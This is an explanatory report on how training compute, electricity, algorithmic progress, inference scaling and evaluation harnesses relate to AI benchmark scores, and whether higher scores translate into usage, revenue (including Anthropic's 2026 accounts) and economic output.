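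Developers can therefore afford expensive electricity, but they may not get it quickly. Epoch AI reports that US requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. Gas turbines are faster, and Ostrovsky notes that xAI used them to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in chips, a year's delay costs far more than paying more for electricity.

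### Are gigawatts a good measure of training effort?

Power is only a rough guide to training effort, even when the figure for a run is accurate. The amount of computing a megawatt supports depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's newest chips, has about 1,400. A run at Horinger would therefore need almost three times as much power as one at Lake Mariner to do the same work in the same time. The power needed also depends on the algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, and needed only around 3 MW.

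The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research-and-development compute spending at some developers, as the first section mentioned. Suppose a final run needs 150 MW for 100 days and makes up exactly a quarter of that spending, and the other work uses energy in proportion to its cost. All the research and development would then use as much energy as a 164 MW load running for a year. A developer that trains one large model per year would therefore need more capacity for research and development than the final run alone suggests, and would need it all year.

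Serving users takes additional power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI power. Individual companies can differ widely from this average. EPRI reports that Facebook used 10% of its AI capacity for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference in 2022, while OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training models, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research in 2024.

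The next table lists figures for individual models. All are outside estimates, and the range for Gemini 2.5 indicates how uncertain such estimates can be.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 22 MW |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Around 2 × 10^26, very uncertain | No estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | 20 to 200 MW |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 150 MW |
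| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Probably 150 MW or more |

No reliable figure for training compute or power seems to be public for the leading models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder. Ostrovsky's figure of 10^26 FLOP for recent frontier training is an order of magnitude, not an estimate for any of these models. To calculate the power used in a training run, outsiders would need to know how many chips of each type the developer used, and at how many sites. To calculate the compute, they would also need the run's length, number format and utilisation.

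## How much of a benchmark gain comes from training compute?

Outsiders can't work out the missing figures for training compute from the models' scores, because models that took very different amounts of compute to train can reach the same score threshold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, includes data on two such models. Grok 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both scored at least 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in 2025, less than three months apart. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the DeepSeek model 3.8 × 10^24, about 130 times less.

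A score can rise because the developer used more training compute, because better algorithms and data achieved more with the same compute, because the model does more computing for each answer, or because testers give it a better harness. A new release often changes all four, and a leaderboard shows only the combined effect. Suppose a new model scores 20 points more than the old one, with three times the training compute, cleaner data, five times as many reasoning tokens and a new memory tool. Measuring what each change contributed would require varying one and holding the other three fixed. Outsiders can do this for reasoning effort and the harness by changing one at a time on the same model. But they can't retrain the model with less compute, so they have to estimate the effect of training compute by comparing many models.

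### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Despite the name, this includes the effect of better data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues start from the capability scale behind the ECI, in its original units. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

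C = k × ln(F) + b.

Here k determines how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

e^(Δb / k).

To estimate k, they use three families of Meta's models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so the differences within a family should come mainly from compute. The average k is 0.168. With that value they calculate b for the frontier models whose compute is known, and find that b rose by 0.297 per year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, per year.

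Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units per year. If algorithms and data contributed 0.30 units, the remaining 0.25 would require about 4.5 times as much training compute each year, which is close to the actual growth in compute for the largest training runs. By this rough calculation, training compute accounts for a little less than half of the gain. But the equation has no term for inference compute. A model that scores higher because it reasons for longer gets a higher b, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from inference compute.

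The sixfold figure is also very uncertain: Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they estimated from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain per year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a 20-fold gain. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the gain was only 2.7-fold. That method probably underestimates the gain, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the benefit of the algorithms is attributed to compute.

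### Catching up with an earlier model

MIRI instead measures how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. For each of several scores on the Intelligence Index, it fits a line to the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had. The slope gives the rate at which the required compute falls. The median across the scores is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

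Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while MIRI includes them.

The rates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is a reason to be cautious about the method. The highest rate comes from a line that begins with Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Algorithms almost certainly did not improve that much in a week. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, argued that MIRI's results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When MIRI's analyst left both out, the median stayed at 16 and the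 weighted average fell only to 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still considers the estimate too high, partly because developers tune newer models to benchmarks, but he agrees that the older figure of threefold per year is too low for catch-up. That figure came from a 2024 paper covering pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, up to 2023.

Higher inference costs can partly offset a saving in training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run, because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token.

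| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues: models with the most efficient algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI: catch-up, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 across scores |
| MIRI: overall judgement on catch-up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a personal opinion essay, estimates the overall rate at about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's analyst predicted that by 29 September 2026 a developer would reach 65 on the Intelligence Index with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of what DeepSeek had used. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so a score of 65 on the current version would not test the prediction.

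### What a yearly gain does to a fixed score

Even the lower estimates imply very large savings within a few years. The next table starts with a score that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach, about as much as Grok 4 used.

| Yearly gain | Time to halve the compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 8.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
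| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^22 |

With a sixfold gain each year, a developer could reach the score after two years with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. On the same chips, the power needed for the run would fall from 105 MW to about 3 MW. If the developer instead kept the compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would achieve as much after two years as 36 times that amount would have at the start.

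The table is based on the assumption that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be wrong. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Part of the transformer's advantage therefore appears only with more compute, so it makes little sense to credit the increase from 6.3 to 26 to either the algorithm or compute alone. The experiment used tiny models, so the pattern may not hold at the scale of frontier training.

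Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A developer with a small budget probably couldn't have made these advances, though it may be able to copy them later.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at high reasoning effort, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That difference is about as much as frontier models usually gain in a year.

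More compute helped GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used the Llama 3 models to predict how well a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should perform, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well. In Ho's equation, a tenfold increase in compute accounts for 0.39 of the 0.49 units by which GPT-4.5 exceeds GPT-4. This leaves only 0.10 for about two years of better algorithms and data. The average rate of progress would predict about 0.6, so it can evidently be far off for a single model.

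Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. Post-training then adjusts it for useful work, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. The factor of ten is rough, because the data are limited and the saving depends on the benchmark.

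OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold per year.

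This comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. It is also not always clear what counts as part of a run. If a large model writes training data for a small one, a full count of the small model's training compute might include the compute that went into the large one.

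Epoch AI expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this prediction because OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-6 Astra.

### Longer answers

Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate this effect from the benefit of training. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He draws a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and uses it to estimate the model's score at the older model's answer length. He attributes the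 gain over the older model at that length to training, and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to training and half to inference. To measure the effect of training, they switched off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's separate reasoning. Ord points out that its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so their figure for training included some extra inference.

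Ord's percentages don't mean that Anthropic could have gotten most of the gain without the training. As he says, RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained little from the same number of tokens. The analysis also compares only two models, and Ord only assumes that one was built on the other.

Ord (2025) goes further in *How Well Does RL Scale?* and argues that the gains from RL at a fixed answer length are too small to drive AI progress. Part of his evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase roughly 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase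 in inference compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that RL does help largely by making longer answers useful, but that the figure of 10,000 is unreliable. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better RL methods can be much more efficient. In one study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute under one method as under another, though at a much smaller scale than o1. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects developers to return to pre-training once they run out of RL gains that take little compute, and then to combine all three kinds of compute.

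### How long does the extra cost last?

A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the cost of a long answer recurs with every request. Ord therefore sees inference scaling as a lasting expense. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year.

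Costs fall partly because small models are trained to imitate the reasoning of large ones, newer models reach the answer in fewer tokens, and software and chips become more efficient. If answers become 30 times as expensive, as in Ord's most extreme case, a five- to tenfold yearly fall would cancel the increase in about 18 to 25 months.

These savings may slow. Epoch AI suspects that models lose general ability below a certain size, and notes that heavily distilled models are often less reliable outside benchmarks. In May 2026 it also expected a shortage of computing capacity to make access to frontier models more expensive, and expected everyday users to move to smaller ones.

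Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that part of the growth in token use comes from longer tasks, for which people would also charge more, so not all of the growth is a burden in Ord's sense.

### The same model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can change without any change in training. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between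 steps and compresses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter harness adds 36 points over the Standard harness when both use maximum effort, and 45 points when both use high effort. Astra scores 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

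The better harness also reduced compute. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter. A higher score doesn't always require more compute, because an agent that forgets its earlier reasoning has to work out the same things again at each step.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving the reasoning and compressing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra found a larger gain in percentage points. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings, so the benefit of the harness depends partly on training.

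Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points came from changing Astra's harness and effort setting. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use Astra. Neither result shows how much of the 55-point lead came from training compute.

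### From a score back to training compute

Ho's equation also allows an analyst to start from a difference in capability and work backwards. If two models have the same algorithms and data, and the first is more capable by ΔC, then

compute of the first / compute of the second = e^(ΔC / k).

At the average k, a typical year's gain of 0.55 units would take 26 times as much compute. The values of k from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 give 16 and 98 times, so a small difference in k changes the result greatly. A difference in algorithms can make the result meaningless. For example, the formula implies that GPT-5 used about 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, but it very likely used less.

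The calculation is more useful for models of different sizes from the same family, tested with the same harness and token limit. A higher score is then good evidence of more training compute, and k gives a rough estimate of how much more. For a leading commercial model, a score alone is not enough to determine the compute or power used to train it.

A score is more informative about how much compute other developers would need. Once a model with known training compute has reached a score, later developers shouldn't need more compute to match it, and they may need far less, as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did. But the compute figure for a training run generally leaves out experiments and any larger model whose answers the developer used as training data.

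## Do higher scores lead to more use, revenue and output?

If benchmarks measure how useful a model is, customers should turn to a new model most for the kinds of work where its scores improved most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar on 2 December 2026, is probably the most direct test of this so far. They found a weak relation between scores and use. Other evidence comes from company accounts, which show what customers pay, and from studies of what people produce with AI.

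### Scores and use in 19 departments

Mokski and Sarkar sorted the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, by department, such as engineering or marketing. For each of 19 departments, they calculated how much the score improved from GPT-5.5, released in April, to GPT-5.6, released in July. They compared this with the change in the share of the department's requests that went to frontier models, which they define as OpenAI's large reasoning models. They measured that change relative to the starting share, so a rise from 2% to 3% counts as much as one from 20% to 30%.

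The correlation between benchmark gains and usage growth across departments was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Its square is about 0.12, so in a straight-line fit the benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variance in usage growth. The rest comes from other factors and measurement error.

Nineteen departments are a small sample. The standard calculation, which treats them as independent, gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.14 to 0.69. If scores and use were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 15% of the time. The true correlation could also be stronger than the measured 0.34, because noise in the scores tends to lower the measured value. If the study used the 220 public GDPval tasks, each department had fewer than 12 on average. If half of the variance in the measured gains were noise and the usage figures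 were exact, the underlying correlation would be about 0.48.

OpenAI found that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests per active user rose 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. Some of this growth may come from users sending the same questions to a newer model, which adds to frontier use without giving AI any more work. If more than 16% of requests already went to frontier models in April, requests to other models per user must have fallen.

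### Did the better scores cause the extra use?

GPT-5.6 differed from GPT-5.5 in more than its scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) advertised that the new flagship model used fewer tokens and had a lower estimated cost than earlier models. OpenAI also launched an agent for office tasks at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the agent helped most in the departments where GDPval scores rose most, use there could have grown even without a better model.

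Demand may also influence scores. OpenAI says it makes targeted efforts to improve its models on evaluations such as GDPval. If it concentrates on departments where customers are already using AI more, both scores and use will rise there. Starting levels matter too. A department that rarely used frontier models can easily double its share, and if the old model was bad at that department's work, the new one had more room to improve.

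OpenAI built the benchmark and sells the models, so it has an obvious interest in showing that better models bring more business. It also studied only its own customers, so a company that replaced Claude with GPT-5.6 may look like a new user of frontier AI, and one that moved to Claude disappears from the data. Still, the correlation it published is weak, and Mokski and Sarkar themselves conclude that benchmarks leave out many factors that influence use. To test causation, OpenAI could give a random selection of companies a new model several weeks before the others and compare the two groups' use by department.

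### Revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By its estimate, revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points, so

later revenue / earlier revenue = 10^(gain in ECI / 15).

One ECI point corresponds to about 17% more revenue. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which corresponds to an 8.6-fold annual increase in revenue under the formula.

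Anthropic's revenue has grown slightly faster than that. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025, so revenue grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier.

The formula fits the earlier years less well. Before April 2024, the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year, which should have increased revenue about 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster from 2023 to 2024, although the index also began rising faster during 2024. The company had only begun selling access to Claude in early 2023, and revenue can multiply quickly when it starts from almost nothing.

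Any two quantities that grow steadily will appear closely related, whether or not one affects the other. For example, the record for power at a single AI data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, while Anthropic's revenue has grown almost ninefold a year. This doesn't mean that using more electricity in itself raises revenue. Scores and revenue also have causes in common. Investors' money pays for both better models and sales staff, and revenue from one model pays for the chips used to train the next.

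A more informative test is whether revenue grows unusually fast after an unusually large jump in scores. At 14 ECI points a year, the formula predicts revenue growth of about 71% per quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Claude Fable 5 had set an ECI record in June, just before the slower quarter. This fits poorly with the idea that revenue closely follows the best score, but it doesn't disprove the relation, because customers may need more than three months to adopt a model.

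In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive in practice compared with OpenAI's. He also mentions Fable's data-retention rules and claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. He expected Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, to speed up growth again. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) gives an annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. That is a rise of about 14%, which would compound to 48% over three months, almost the same as in the third quarter.

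Supply also limits revenue. In its prospectus, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing capacity. A better model may then increase unmet demand instead of sales, and revenue may jump later when new chips arrive.

### What Anthropic earns and spends on compute

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It added its third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

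The next table compares Anthropic's revenue with its spending on compute and infrastructure. The quarterly revenue and operating results come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which notes that the interim accounts are unaudited. The 2025 compute figure comes from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which describes it as a threefold rise from 2024. The ratios for the second and third quarters come from Sacra, an investment-research site. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

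| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | About $2.4 billion | About $0.16 | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $0.63 | −$8.06 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
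| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic went from spending much more on compute than it earned to earning about twice its compute spending. But the ratio of revenue to compute spending doesn't show the profit on an average request. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, the compute bill covers training as well as serving customers. If Anthropic postponed a large training run, it would earn more per dollar of compute that quarter even if customers used Claude as before.

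The ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The operating loss also includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

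Revenue per dollar of compute also depends on prices. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts lowered prices in the third quarter. If customers had used just as much at second-quarter prices, revenue would have been about $600 million higher and would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. They would probably have used less, however, so the cuts reduced revenue by less than that.

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of this to convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value as Anthropic did. This part of the loss does not show whether revenue from customers covers the cost of the models.

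Future computing costs are a more serious concern. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts for about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. If revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, those payments would equal 86% of revenue, compared with 58% for compute in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may spread some payments over several years in its accounts, but the company is clearly counting on much higher revenue. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect Anthropic to have a full year of positive free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, until 2030.

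### Whose use does the revenue measure?

Customers who pay by usage accounted for $24.2 billion of the $30.7 billion rise in Anthropic's nine-month revenue. Usage-based revenue is a better sign of use than subscriptions, which people may pay for and forget. Much of the growth also came from existing customers. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that this means customers who together spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900. The figure includes customers who cut their spending or left.

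But Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of the nine-month revenue, or some $8 billion. If one of them moved its traffic to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue could fall noticeably without any change in its models' scores. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers and customers, so some of the money passes back and forth among the same companies.

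Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That would be roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. These customers probably include other AI developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. These developers may well choose a model for its high scores, but their spending doesn't show that Claude is useful for ordinary office work.

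### From activity to output

Revenue shows what customers are willing to pay for AI, but not how much more they produce with it. At Anthropic, an extreme case, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in September Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. These figures can't be used to calculate the value of the extra code, because the periods differ and revenue depends on much besides code, but the company clearly didn't become 45 times as productive.

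The amount of code written is an easy measure of productivity to collect, but a program can get longer because it does more or because nobody has tidied it up. Measures closer to the customer are usually better evidence of output, but they also depend on more factors unrelated to AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan summarised their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

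Most of the gain can disappear before release. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to finish a version of a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If design, testing and approval take as long as before, the team will finish versions only about 30% more often. To release much more, it would have to speed up the other 64% of the work. Alternatively, the extra activity may go into larger releases or into fixing bad code written by the AI. The totals fit all of these explanations.

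Downloads are a stricter test than releases because somebody has to want the software, but still an incomplete one. When every developer publishes more, the programs compete for the same users. A company's internal tools may save its staff a lot of time without any outside downloads. Better software may keep existing users happy without attracting new ones.

The evidence on profit is similar. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. A survey like this can track what companies do and what their managers believe, but it can't establish what profits would have been without AI. The 37% also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would not change if the effect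 doubled at every company that already reported one. A company that has just started using agents also pays for software, training and reorganisation before it sees most of the benefit.

### Why can use lag behind scores?

Companies with access to the same models use them in very different amounts. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June, companies in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as those in the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. Ranking companies this way guarantees a gap, but not that it will widen. Since both groups had the same models available, the models' scores alone can't explain the gap. But a better model may do more for companies that have already connected it to their work.

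Integration seems to be part of the explanation. To prepare a sales proposal, for example, an agent needs the company's customer records and past proposals. Plugins connect the agent to such data and tools. In the top group, 21% of active users used them, compared with 9% in the middle group. At OpenAI itself, the figure was 95%. These differences don't prove that plugins cause heavier use, because a company that wants to use AI heavily will also install more plugins.

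Checking the work is another obstacle. OpenAI says agents spread first in software development because code gives them clear context and tests make the results easier to verify. Other office tasks are harder to specify and often have no clear test of success. The GDPval study showed that even good results take time to review.

Some customers also prefer reliability to peak ability. When GPT-5.6 came out, Axios reported that some testers considered Anthropic's Fable more intelligent but GPT-5.6 more dependable for regular tasks. These are only impressions, but a company that processes thousands of routine invoices has good reason to choose the more dependable model, even if the other one solves harder mathematics problems.

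Reorganising a company takes longer than installing a model. In 2025 OpenAI's chief economist, quoted by the technology site LeadDev, compared AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which created significant economic value only after companies had put their capabilities to use on a large scale. If an agent drafts contracts in minutes but the legal department approves them once a week, the faster drafting makes little difference to the customer until the company changes the approval process.

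### Why can use grow faster than scores?

Use can also jump after a small improvement. In the GDPval study, trying GPT-5 saved time only if professionals accepted more than about 28% of its work. If that share rises from 25% to 30%, the model starts saving time instead of wasting it, and a company might go from not using it to using it every day. The same five-point gain matters less to a company that already accepts 60% of the results. Different departments reach this threshold at different times, which may be one reason for the low correlation in OpenAI's study.

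Lower prices have a similar effect. Suppose a company's agent costs $10 per attempt, including review, and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $20. If a success is worth $15, the company won't use the agent. If the cost falls to $7 per attempt, each success costs $14 and the agent becomes worthwhile, although its benchmark score hasn't changed.

Where few people use agents, even a modest number of new users produces a high growth rate. According to OpenAI, the number of weekly users of its agent Codex grew 108-fold in corporate legal departments and 41-fold in sales from February to June 2026, but only fivefold in engineering. Engineers had started earlier, so their fivefold growth may represent more additional users than the 108-fold growth in legal departments. GDPval scores can't rise at anything like these rates, because they can't exceed 100%.

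Measured growth in use also depends on what is counted. In the 2025 figures quoted by LeadDev, ChatGPT messages had risen eightfold and reasoning tokens per organisation 320-fold. A model that reasons for longer uses more tokens even if its users ask the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

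## How are benchmark results turned into estimates of economic growth?

Economists can't tell from AI's use or revenue how much it adds to a country's output, so they estimate this by working out which tasks AI can make cheaper, how much it saves on them, and what share of the economy those tasks make up. Benchmarks can help with some of these figures. The estimates still range from almost no growth to several times today's growth rates, mainly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon.

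### Hulten's theorem

Suppose an economy spends $100 on producing everything it makes, and $5 of that goes on tasks that AI can help with. If AI makes those tasks 20% cheaper, the same output costs $99, and the dollar saved can pay for something else. Productivity has risen by about 1%. In general,

productivity gain ≈ share of costs in affected tasks × average cost saving.

This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem. The gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), which *AI Economics* (2026), an explainer on a personal website, describes as how efficiently an economy turns inputs into output. Some economists call TFP multifactor productivity.

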